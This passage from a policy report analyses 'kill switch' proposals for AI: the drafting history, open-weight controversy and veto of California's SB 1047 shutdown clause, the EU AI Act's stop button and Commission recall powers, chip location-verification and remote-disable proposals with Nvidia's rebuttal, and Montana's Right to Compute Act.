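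The February version required operators to be able to do this "in the event of an emergency", but the final text dropped those words without replacing them. Operators also had no duty to publish the conditions under which they would cut off a customer, so a customer would have had to check its contract. The fines were small for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations.

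### How the definition changed

The table follows the definition of a full shutdown through the main versions of 2024.

| Version | What had to stop | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (same on 16 April) | A covered model, with all copies and derivatives | Devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| 5 June | The same | Devices of the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licensed models |
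| 20 June | "Any of" training, a covered model, and all derivatives | Only the derivatives had to be "controlled by a developer" |
| Final text, late August | "All of" the same three | Both the covered model and the derivatives had to be "controlled by a developer" |

The words "a person" were the problem in the first version, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which defined a person as any individual, company or other private group. Read literally, a full shutdown meant stopping the model on everybody's computers, including those of strangers who had downloaded it. Wiener may well have meant only the developer, who had the duty, but the text did not limit it that way. The California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, kept the same definition, word for word.

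Further amendments on 30 April, 16 May and 5 June produced a longer definition. By 5 June it covered the machines of the original developer and of cluster operators. It also excluded any model received under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. This exclusion seems to describe the standard licence under which a company publishes weights for anyone to download. But online chatbot users also accept standard terms that nobody negotiates, so, read literally, the exclusion might have removed ordinary hosted services from the clause, which would have defeated its purpose. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, rightly called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

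The Assembly's privacy committee replaced all of this with the three-part definition, which entered the bill on 20 June. Its staff said the requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers. The new wording would let a developer build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than into the model itself, and would exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. "The open source community can rest easy," the staff wrote, because downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

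The June wording still had two flaws. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the three things, so a developer that could halt its training runs but not a model already in service could claim to meet the definition. It also included only those derivatives the developer controlled, but did not put the same limit on the covered model itself. The second flaw was probably harmless, because exact copies counted as derivatives and the developer would normally hold the original, but a cautious lawyer could have read "a covered model" as the model wherever it ran. The version the legislature passed in late August said "all of" instead of "any of" and applied "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well.

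The amendments narrowed the clause in some ways and broadened it in others. Until June, the bill let a developer avoid the shutdown duty by certifying, even before training, that a model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The committee removed this exemption, partly because developers would have been vouching for models that did not yet exist. It also closed a loophole it had found in the rules on derivative models, which were exempt from most of the bill. A developer could have copied its own model onto other machines and argued that the copy was exempt as a derivative.

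### Four copies of one model

Under the final text, a developer had to be able to stop, for example, a covered model it ran as an online service and a copy that a bank had fine-tuned but that ran on the developer's servers. The developer did not have to be able to stop a copy that hackers had stolen, or one that a university had downloaded after the developer published the weights.

The online service would have been easy to shut down because the developer controls it in every datacentre where it runs. Blocking customers' access would probably not have been enough, because the text referred to ending the model's operation, and the developer's own staff could still use the model.

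The bank's copy also runs on machines that the developer controls, so it plainly falls within the clause's purpose. The wording fits less well, apparently because of a drafting mistake. The final text, unlike the June version, counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. If the bank spent $50,000, its copy would be neither a new covered model nor, on a literal reading, a derivative. The dollar figure came from amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it was meant to free people who fine-tune on a smaller budget from a developer's obligations. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone wanted to exempt cheap fine-tuned copies from the shutdown clause.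 The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the August text, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Under the bill, courts were also to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, so a judge would probably have included the bank's copy.

If the bank had instead passed both fine-tuning thresholds, its copy would have been a new covered model. The bank would have been that model's developer and would have needed its own shutdown capability.

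The clause would not have covered the university's copy. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that a developer that has released a model's weights does not control the copies other people use. The developer would still have had to be able to stop the copies it ran itself. People separately disputed whether other parts of the bill would have discouraged companies from publishing weights.

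The stolen copy is outside the clause for the same reason, although it may be the most dangerous of the four. SB 1047 instead required the developer to put protections against intruders, including sophisticated ones, in place before training began, and to report a theft to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. If the hackers ran their copy on a rented cluster, the operator's duty might have helped, but only if they used enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a finished model takes far less.

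The February wording would have left it unclear whether a full shutdown had to include the stolen copy and the university's copy, because the hackers and the university were each "a person" with a copy on their computers.

Under the final text, a developer's duties did not apply where they would strictly conflict with the terms of a contract with the federal government. If such a contract required a model to run without interruption, the developer might have been able to leave that copy of the model out of its shutdown plans.

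### What the clause left out

No official could have ordered a shutdown, but the attorney general could have sued, and a judge could then have issued an injunction. From February until August, the bill listed full shutdown of a model and deletion of its weights among the remedies a court could order. Calvin noted that the August amendments removed both. The final version still allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge might have ordered a shutdown in an extreme case.

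SB 1047 left each developer to set the conditions for a shutdown in its own protocol, whereas Russell's 2023 proposal would have specified when a developer had to shut a model down. The February 2024 version of the bill required the protocol to describe the conditions that "would require" a full shutdown. By August, the wording was slightly softer, and the protocol had to describe the conditions under which a developer "would enact" one.

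The bill required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown. It did not require a device inside the model or any capability of the model itself, though a summary from the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, described the requirement as a capability "for an AI model" to enact a full shutdown and added that people also called this a kill switch. The bill prescribed no method, so a developer could have met the requirement with ordinary means, such as an up-to-date list of the machines running the model, staff with the authority to stop them, and a tested procedure for doing so.

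The clause also set no time limit beyond the word "promptly" and did not require a shutdown drill. A developer would have had to re-evaluate its safeguards and capabilities once a year, and the auditor would have checked its compliance, but neither rule required a drill.

### Passage and veto

The bill passed by wide margins, though opposition grew. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Senate approved it 32 to 1 on 21 May, before the Assembly rewrote the shutdown definition. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Nine senators opposed the amended bill, although it was in many ways milder than the May version. Bustamante reported for the European Audiovisual Observatory that Wiener had made the August changes in response to advice from industry.

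Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, which kept the clause from becoming law, but he did not give the clause as a reason. His three-page message, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), does not mention a shutdown or a kill switch and describes the bill's duties only as "certain safeguards and policies". News reports of the veto did mention the clause. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies "enable a 'kill switch'" in case AI systems were misused or "went rogue". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) came closer to the final text, reporting that firms would have had to be able to turn off the models "they directly control".

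Newsom objected mainly to the thresholds. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any regulation should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

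The point about small models also applies to the shutdown clause, since the developer of a small model that was very good at designing pathogens would have had no duty to be able to stop it. But Newsom's preferred alternative, judging a system by its actual risks, is hard to apply to this duty, which began before training. At that stage nobody can test the model or be sure how customers will use it, while a developer can estimate the computing power and cost of training. The exemption that the Assembly removed in June had the same problem. Newsom's criteria would have suited rules on releasing or using a model better than a rule on preparing to stop one.

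Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. The legislature did not override the veto of SB 1047, which would have taken two thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

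## Would the SB 1047 clause have ended open-weight AI?

The shutdown clause in SB 1047's final text would not have stopped companies from publishing model weights, because it covered only the copies a developer controlled. Critics had a better case against earlier versions, including the June 2024 text that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked that August. Other duties in the bill, which survived every amendment, could still have led developers to keep some powerful models closed.

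### The case against the clause

Nobody can switch off a model once other people have downloaded it. If the law requires developers to be able to switch off their models, a developer that publishes its weights cannot comply, so it will stop publishing them. The clearest version of this argument is in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* by the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development. The Alliance pointed out that developers lose control of a downloaded model "by design" and asked lawmakers to work out how a "shutdown switch" could function for such models before requiring one. It acknowledged that nobody had yet published a model as large as those the bill covered.

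Y Combinator, which funds young start-ups, made a similar claim in June in a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories argued that the "kill switch" and the safety tests could amount to "a de facto ban on open-source AI development". (Most people in the dispute said "open source" where this report says open-weight.) Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) covered the letter on 24 June, four days after the Assembly narrowed the clause, so the start-ups may have been reacting to the older wording.

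The best-known attack on the clause came from Li (2024). In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, published in Fortune on 6 August, she wrote that every model over a certain threshold would have to include a "kill switch", a mechanism for shutting the program down at any time. She predicted that this would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers who feared that the programs they downloaded and built on "will be deleted" would hesitate to write code and collaborate. She argued that it would also hurt universities, where students learn from open-weight models and researchers have far less data and computing power than big companies.

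The Alliance worried that publishers could not comply with the clause, while Li worried that people's downloaded copies might vanish. These concerns are hard to reconcile. If nobody can reach a downloaded copy, its users have no reason to fear losing it, and if a publisher could build in a switch that reached every copy, it could comply. A critic could reconcile them by arguing that the bill would push publishers to attempt such a switch, but Li did not say this or explain how copies would be deleted. The clause did not require deletion, which appeared in the bill only as a remedy a court could order.

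Andreessen Horowitz, often shortened to a16z, made the most detailed legal case. The firm had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open models. It also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. In its letter to Senator Wiener of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made three arguments about the "kill switch":

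- The June text limited the duty to models the developer controlled only for derivatives. A covered model itself fell under the duty "whether in the control of the developer or not".
- Developers needed the capability before training began, when they could not know whether a model would be covered. In practice, every model would need a kill switch.
- Kill switches are pieces of code that hackers can exploit, like back doors in encryption. Developers would have to choose between vulnerable models and heavy fines, and many would leave California.

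Meta and Andrew Ng, who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, also defended open models, but they mainly objected to parts of the bill other than the shutdown clause. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained in June of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He mainly argued, in the Politico newsletter reposted as *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), that developers would stop releasing their technology openly because they would be liable for events they could not prevent. Ng listed "shutdown capability" among the bill's requirements in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, but he mainly criticized its definition of a hazardous model. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he objected to requirements so ambiguous that companies would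 need lawyers to interpret them.

Some of the criticism was conciliatory. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on open software and models, told Wiener on 8 August that they supported the goal of responsible AI development and appreciated his team's willingness to talk, but thought the bill needed significant changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

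### Wiener's reply

In a public letter on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading". He wrote that the provision applied only to models within the developer's control, as he had always intended. He believed no version had required developers to be able to stop derivatives they no longer controlled, but said the recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

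On 7 August, the day after Li's article, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill would make developers add kill switches to their AI systems. She also argued that developers would stop releasing open models because the bill made them liable for other people's misuse (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that developers were no longer responsible for being able to shut down a model once they had published it.

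Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also made this point to Li, writing that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, went further in *Guide to SB 1047*, arguing that the critics had it "backwards" and that the clause favoured open models. A company that published its model's weights had to be able to stop only the copies it still ran, while a company that kept its model on its own servers had to be able to stop every copy. Mowshowitz supported the bill, but he thought this exemption could turn out to be a serious danger because nobody could stop an open model if that ever became necessary.

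### Who read the text correctly

The text of the February and April versions supported the critics, because the definition covered devices held by any "person". Wiener's claim that the bill had never applied to models outside the developer's control is therefore better evidence of his intent than of what the bill required.

Li, a16z and Lofgren, though, were writing about the bill as amended on 20 June, seven weeks before Li's article. That amendment exempted derivatives outside the developer's control, but did not expressly exempt the covered model itself. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which examined this version, listed the scope of the kill switch among four subjects on which opponents had misrepresented the bill, but called Li's claim "more ambiguous" than the others.

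Brookings wrote that Li claimed the clause would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control models after release. Her article does not contain that reasoning, which is stronger than the argument she made. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarised her more accurately, as warning that people would be reluctant to build on models that somebody could make inoperative. The gap in the June wording supports a16z's first argument much more than Li's fear of deletion. Brookings also wrote that versions before June had "unambiguously" required developer control, which does not fit the February and April texts.

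A court would probably have rejected a16z's reading. Every downloaded copy of a model counted as a derivative, so the reading would have made the exemption for derivatives almost meaningless. The firm itself noted in the same letter that courts look at context, purpose and legislative history when a law's words are unclear. SB 1047's legislative history included the committee's assurance that the bill covered only models developers "themselves control".

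Still, a company about to spend more than $100 million on a model it meant to publish could reasonably have wanted more than a good chance of winning in court. Before the late-August text closed the gap with four words, Wiener twice told opponents that the text was clear. After that change, the claim that the clause forbade publishing was wrong.

The other two arguments in a16z's letter were always weaker. A developer had to estimate its training costs at the start, so a company close to the bill's $100 million threshold might be unsure whether the bill covered it, but one planning a $5 million run would not be. The June text also didn't require any code inside the model that hackers could exploit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had rewritten the definition partly to avoid that. An intruder who took control of a company's servers could cause an outage,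 but this is true of any online service. It is not much like a back door in encryption, which exposes the secrets of everyone who uses it.

### What remained after the August amendment

Fixing the clause did not settle whether companies would keep publishing their largest models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Meta's biggest open-weight model at the time, with 405 billion parameters, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The article predicted that the next generation would cross it. Meta would then have needed to be able to stop the copies it controlled, which would have been easy, and to have a safety and security protocol, which the article considered the most important requirement.

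The protocol had to explain how the developer would avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, to put safeguards on the model and its derivatives. The developer's tests had to account for people modifying the model later. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

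These rules were the same for open and closed models, but they would have been much harder to meet for open ones. Suppose tests show that a model refuses to help design a pathogen, but gives expert help once someone has trained the refusals away. A company that hosts the model can keep others from altering the weights, monitor how customers use it, and close suspicious accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this. Brookings cited a finding that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. An open-weight model therefore has to be judged by what it can do without its safeguards. Brookings accepted that a jury might find it careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities.

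The original developer also remained responsible for any version that somebody else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But it was liable for harm only if its own lack of care had caused or materially enabled that harm, and help from the model did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found it elsewhere. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the damage anyway.

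The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* opposed the bill. It conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open-source developers but that compliance would still be "a significant burden". He stressed how hard it is for these developers to track the changes others make.

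Supporters answered that developers already owe the public reasonable care. Victims can sue a careless company under existing law, so the bill would have discouraged publication only to the extent that it went further. It would have done so by letting the attorney general seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and by giving plaintiffs a published protocol to measure the company against. Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability is narrower than it looks, because software contracts often rule out negligence claims for purely economic losses. That is a fair point about customers, but people injured in an attack usually have no contract with the developer.

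I think the R Street prediction was too broad, because developers could still have published a model that stayed harmless without its safeguards, provided they met the requirements for testing, paperwork and an audit. The bill would probably have ended open release for models that could seriously help someone build a weapon, which supporters would have considered the intended result. Nobody could know in 2024 how many future models would be that dangerous, or how cautiously companies would behave while courts worked out what "reasonable" meant.

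### Two pictures of one phrase

Opponents used "kill switch" to mean a device inside the model. Li wrote in her article that models would "include" one, and Lofgren wrote in her letter that developers would "add" them to their systems. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in June that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models". a16z described the switch as a piece of code.

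Some opponents applied the phrase even more broadly. The NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capital firms, listed a "kill switch" to disable a model among the bill's penalties, along with fines and prison. It may have meant the full shutdown that, until August, the bill would have let a court order. CalChamber (2024), the state Chamber's news service, applied the phrase to the separate duty on operators of computing clusters. Its 9 August article still described a shutdown "in the event of an emergency" and a new division inside the Department of Technology, although the June amendments had removed both.

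Wiener used the phrase "kill switch" only to reject it. He wrote instead of an "emergency shutdown provision", and listed being able to shut down a model "still in one's possession" among several basic precautions. Andreessen Horowitz replied that this conceded the bill required a kill switch. The bill's own term, "full shutdown", did not help him, because it also suggests stopping every copy everywhere. His description left out that a developer had to have the shutdown capability before training began and commit in writing to the conditions for using it, which is more than most people would understand by a basic precaution.

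Journalists often took a middle course. A June news report, reposted as *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024), used "kill switch" in its headline but "so-called kill switch" in the text. It also repeated the claim that the bill would prevent companies such as Meta from offering open models.

### What the dispute changed

The clearest effect was on the definition of a full shutdown. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener promised to change the bill to meet open-source concerns, including by limiting the shutdown duty. The Assembly committee's rewrite in June limited that duty, and the August wording closed the gap a16z had pointed out, though the public record does not show whether a16z's letter prompted the fix.

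Lawmakers also gave the open-source community a seat on the board that would oversee the rules, and its own advisory committee. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the committee's guidelines could only add to the burdens on open models, and that any tax credits the committee recommended would need a separate law.

The evidence that the dispute influenced the veto is weak. Newsom's veto message does not mention a shutdown, and the legislature had corrected the wording a month earlier. The evidence for an influence mostly concerns Li. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that a letter from members of Congress and a statement by former Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited her article. Fortune (2024) reported that when Newsom vetoed the bill, he named Li to lead a group that would propose new guardrails.

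Lovely also criticised Li's article for not disclosing that a16z had invested in her start-up, World Labs. In *Lies and deception*, he presented her as one of the reputable people through whom the firm's misleading claims had spread. Readers should have known about the investment, but it does not show that she took the argument from the firm, and her reasoning about deleted programs differs from a16z's reading of the definition.

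House Science Committee Democrats also objected on other grounds, arguing in a later letter to the Speaker of the Assembly that the standards and tests the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the requirements might be impossible for open-source developers to meet, and criticized a patchwork of regulations.

If Li's article did sway Newsom, it was apparently on points other than the kill switch. She had called the bill's threshold arbitrary and complained that it ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. Newsom also objected to the threshold, and said the bill ignored how people would actually use a system. Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, but Newsom had not said he was protecting open models from a kill switch.

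## Which other measures of 2023 to 2025 were called kill switches?

Newsom's veto left California without a shutdown requirement, but the European Union had already enacted two ways of stopping AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, provides for a stop button that people supervising certain AI systems can use, and it lets the European Commission have a model taken off the market. Neither provision uses the words "kill switch", but each fits one of the phrase's meanings. In the United States, reporters and companies used the phrase for proposals to control AI chips remotely, and Montana's legislature considered a shutdown requirement for AI that runs critical infrastructure.

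### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. According to the European Commission's online edition of the provision, *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and guard against trusting the system too readily. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

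The person who presses the button works for the deployer, the organisation using the system. The provider must make it possible to stop the system, but the Act requires this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs a literal button.

Of the AI measures, this one is closest to the emergency stop on a factory machine. As with the machine, the words "safe state" matter because an abrupt stop can do harm. If software that adjusts the pressure in a water network froze halfway through a change, it might leave the network in a worse condition. A safe halt might mean returning to fixed settings or handing control of the valves to an engineer.

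For much high-risk software, though, a stop button does little. If a recruitment program wrongly ranks a good candidate last, halting it does not help her. The recruiter has to notice the mistake and reverse it, which is listed as a separate ability. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one specialist warned that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. People do not always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because they often cannot see how it reached them.

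Article 14 was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026 the European Union postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the new dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A recruitment program sold in 2026 and never significantly redesigned might therefore never need a stop control under the Act.

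The same amendment removed machinery from the products that Article 14 governs directly. Separate machinery law, which already requires emergency stops on most machines, is to include corresponding requirements for AI.

### The Commission's power over models

Article 93 covers general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots and many other products, and lets the European Commission act against the provider of a model rather than the user of one system. According to the Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is a shutdown order in the terms used earlier, but it reaches only the European market. A provider could comply by closing its service to European customers while running the same model elsewhere, and no recall could retrieve open-weight copies that people had already downloaded.

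The Act lets the Commission "request" measures and fine a provider that ignores a request. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition, so these measures need only meet the general requirement of being "necessary and appropriate". That requirement gives the Commission considerable discretion, but a provider can contest in court whether a measure meets it.

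The Commission may also open a formal dialogue with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This procedure suits a company that disputes how dangerous its model is, but it would work much less well if an AI system were copying itself onto other people's computers, because the danger could spread during the talks.

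These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of a company's global annual turnover and describes informal compliance talks as the "first tool of choice". The Commission's AI Office had already been holding such talks for a year and planned to use its formal powers where talks were not enough. The Commission's press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

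### A switch in the chip

Unlike the two EU provisions, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) focuses on hardware. The paper had nineteen authors, including Yoshua Bengio and five people from OpenAI. It argues that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large AI developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that can be counted and withheld, and very few companies can make them.

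The paper discussed many uses of this fact, and most did not involve switching anything off. Governments might, for instance, keep a register of advanced chips or direct computing power to research that benefits the public. The enforcement ideas included limits on how many chips can be linked together, and chips that need a digital licence and run slowly or not at all once it expires. Another was to require several parties to give their approval before a very large training run could begin. The University of Cambridge, where some of the authors worked, called this a "start switch" in its announcement.

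The technology news site The Register reported that the paper had suggested building remote kill switches into AI hardware. The term fit the expiring licence, but not the register of chips or the start switch, which would prevent a training run from beginning. The paper presented these mechanisms as options to investigate and acknowledged that attackers might exploit a badly designed one. At this stage, the phrase still described a safeguard against dangerous AI.

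American lawmakers wanted control over chips for a different reason, to stop smugglers from getting them to China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025, would have required a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. Exporters would have had to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill did not require a way to turn chips off, but it would have ordered a study of further measures, including ways to alter the functioning of chips that smugglers had acquired. Congress did not pass it in 2025.

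A location check can work without any control over the chip. A server in a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip returns a response signed with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, which rules out mainland China.

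Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, went further that spring, saying he wanted chips both to report their location and to be unable to start without a valid export licence. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* described the plan, without naming him, as "on-chip location verification and boot restrictions". The boot restrictions would disable the chip itself, so "kill switch" is a reasonable name for them.

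### Nvidia caught between two governments

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The US government had blocked its sale in April and relented in July. In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) quoted a report of the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

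The Chinese statement cited the American calls for tracking and claimed that the tracking and remote shutdown technologies for Nvidia's chips were "mature". This may mean only that someone knew how to build them. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors and to supply documents, but it published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

Nvidia replied within a week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia assured Chinese customers that its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, had no kill switches, and told American politicians that they should not require any. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identified the author as David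 Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former American government cybersecurity official.

By August 2025, "kill switch" had become the name of a threat. The Chinese regulator feared that America might use one against China, and Nvidia agreed that such a device would be dangerous but denied that it existed. Remote control that a government worried about smuggled chips sees as a safeguard looks like a weapon to a country that depends on those chips. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in denying that the device existed, since few foreign customers would want to buy a chip that Washington could disable.

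### The security argument and the answer to it

Reber argued that a hidden or compulsory control creates a single point of failure. Anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw in the mechanism can use it too, and the chip's owner cannot remove it because it is part of the hardware. He called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI datacentres, so an attacker might do far more damage than the smugglers the control was meant to stop.

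Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the American government promoted from 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but gave the authorities a way to decrypt them, and researchers soon found flaws in the design. He also rejected a comparison with the remote lock on a smartphone, because the phone's owner controls that lock and can choose whether to use it.

Andreessen Horowitz had made much the same argument against SB 1047 a year earlier. The argument was weak in that case because the bill did not require any new mechanism in the product, but it is much stronger against a chip that accepts remote shutdown commands.

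But the argument depends on the design. A chip could instead need a new licence every few months, which its owner would load and the chip would check offline, so a hacker would have no remote command to send. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described a version of this in early 2024, called "offline licensing". Thieves who stole the key that signs the licences could keep smuggled chips running, but they could not use it to shut down a hospital. An attack on the licensing office, or a political decision by the government behind it, could still stop renewals for everyone. Longer licences would reduce that danger but make the control slower to take effect.

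A requirement limited to datacentre chips would not affect the hospital scanners. A feature that a public law requires is also not secret, unlike most back doors, although a customer in Shanghai may not be reassured by knowing about a switch he cannot control.

None of this shows that a secure version exists. Nobody had tested one at scale by the end of 2025, and the designers would have to protect it against owners with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. The argument is weakest against location checks, because a chip that only responds to a location check has no shutdown function for an attacker to exploit. Nvidia seems to have partly accepted this distinction. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built optional software for customers that could help verify where its chips were. Nvidia still maintained that its chips had no kill switch.

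### Montana's missing shutdown clause

In January 2025 Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, introduced a bill with a short shutdown clause. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was mainly meant to limit the state's power to restrict private ownership and use of computers. But it made an exception for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Anyone using such a system would have had to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board Zolnikov serves.

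Montana's requirement was close to the safety brake that Microsoft had proposed in 2023. It applied to the plant's operator rather than the model's developer, and it concerned one AI system's control over one facility. The bill also used California's term "full shutdown", and required operators to consider "as appropriate" the disruption a shutdown might cause. In SB 1047 the term meant stopping every copy of a model that the developer controlled. Montana's bill did not define it, but from the context it meant disconnecting the AI from the plant.

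The third and most demanding duty would have required operators to test a plan for running the facility without AI and to review it every year. Disabling the AI system at a waterworks does little good if nobody on duty still knows how to set the pumps by hand.

The Montana Legislature removed all of these duties before passing the bill and required a risk management policy instead. The enacted *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the operator to develop a reasonable policy "after deploying the system" and consider the guidance in a recognised framework. The act sets no deadline, requires no tests and provides no penalty. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

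The amendments also narrowed the rule to "critical" AI, meaning systems that make or substantially influence a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. The act lists examples of interests important enough to justify restricting computers, and the amendments removed the ability to shut down AI in infrastructure from that list. The list is open-ended, so a later shutdown law might still survive a challenge.

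The act's operative text does not contain the word "shutdown". But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes one of the frameworks that an operator may consult, and it advises organisations to have ways to disengage or deactivate AI systems that misbehave. A careful operator might therefore adopt a stop control, though the act does not require one.

Several accounts of the new law missed the change. westernmt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, published days after Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill, listed "a shutdown mechanism" and compulsory annual reviews among the law's safeguards. The same mistake appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* and in the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, a 2026 post by a Michigan think tank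 that favours such laws. The last two also quoted a phrase limiting government power to interests "in public health or safety", which was in the original bill but not in the act.

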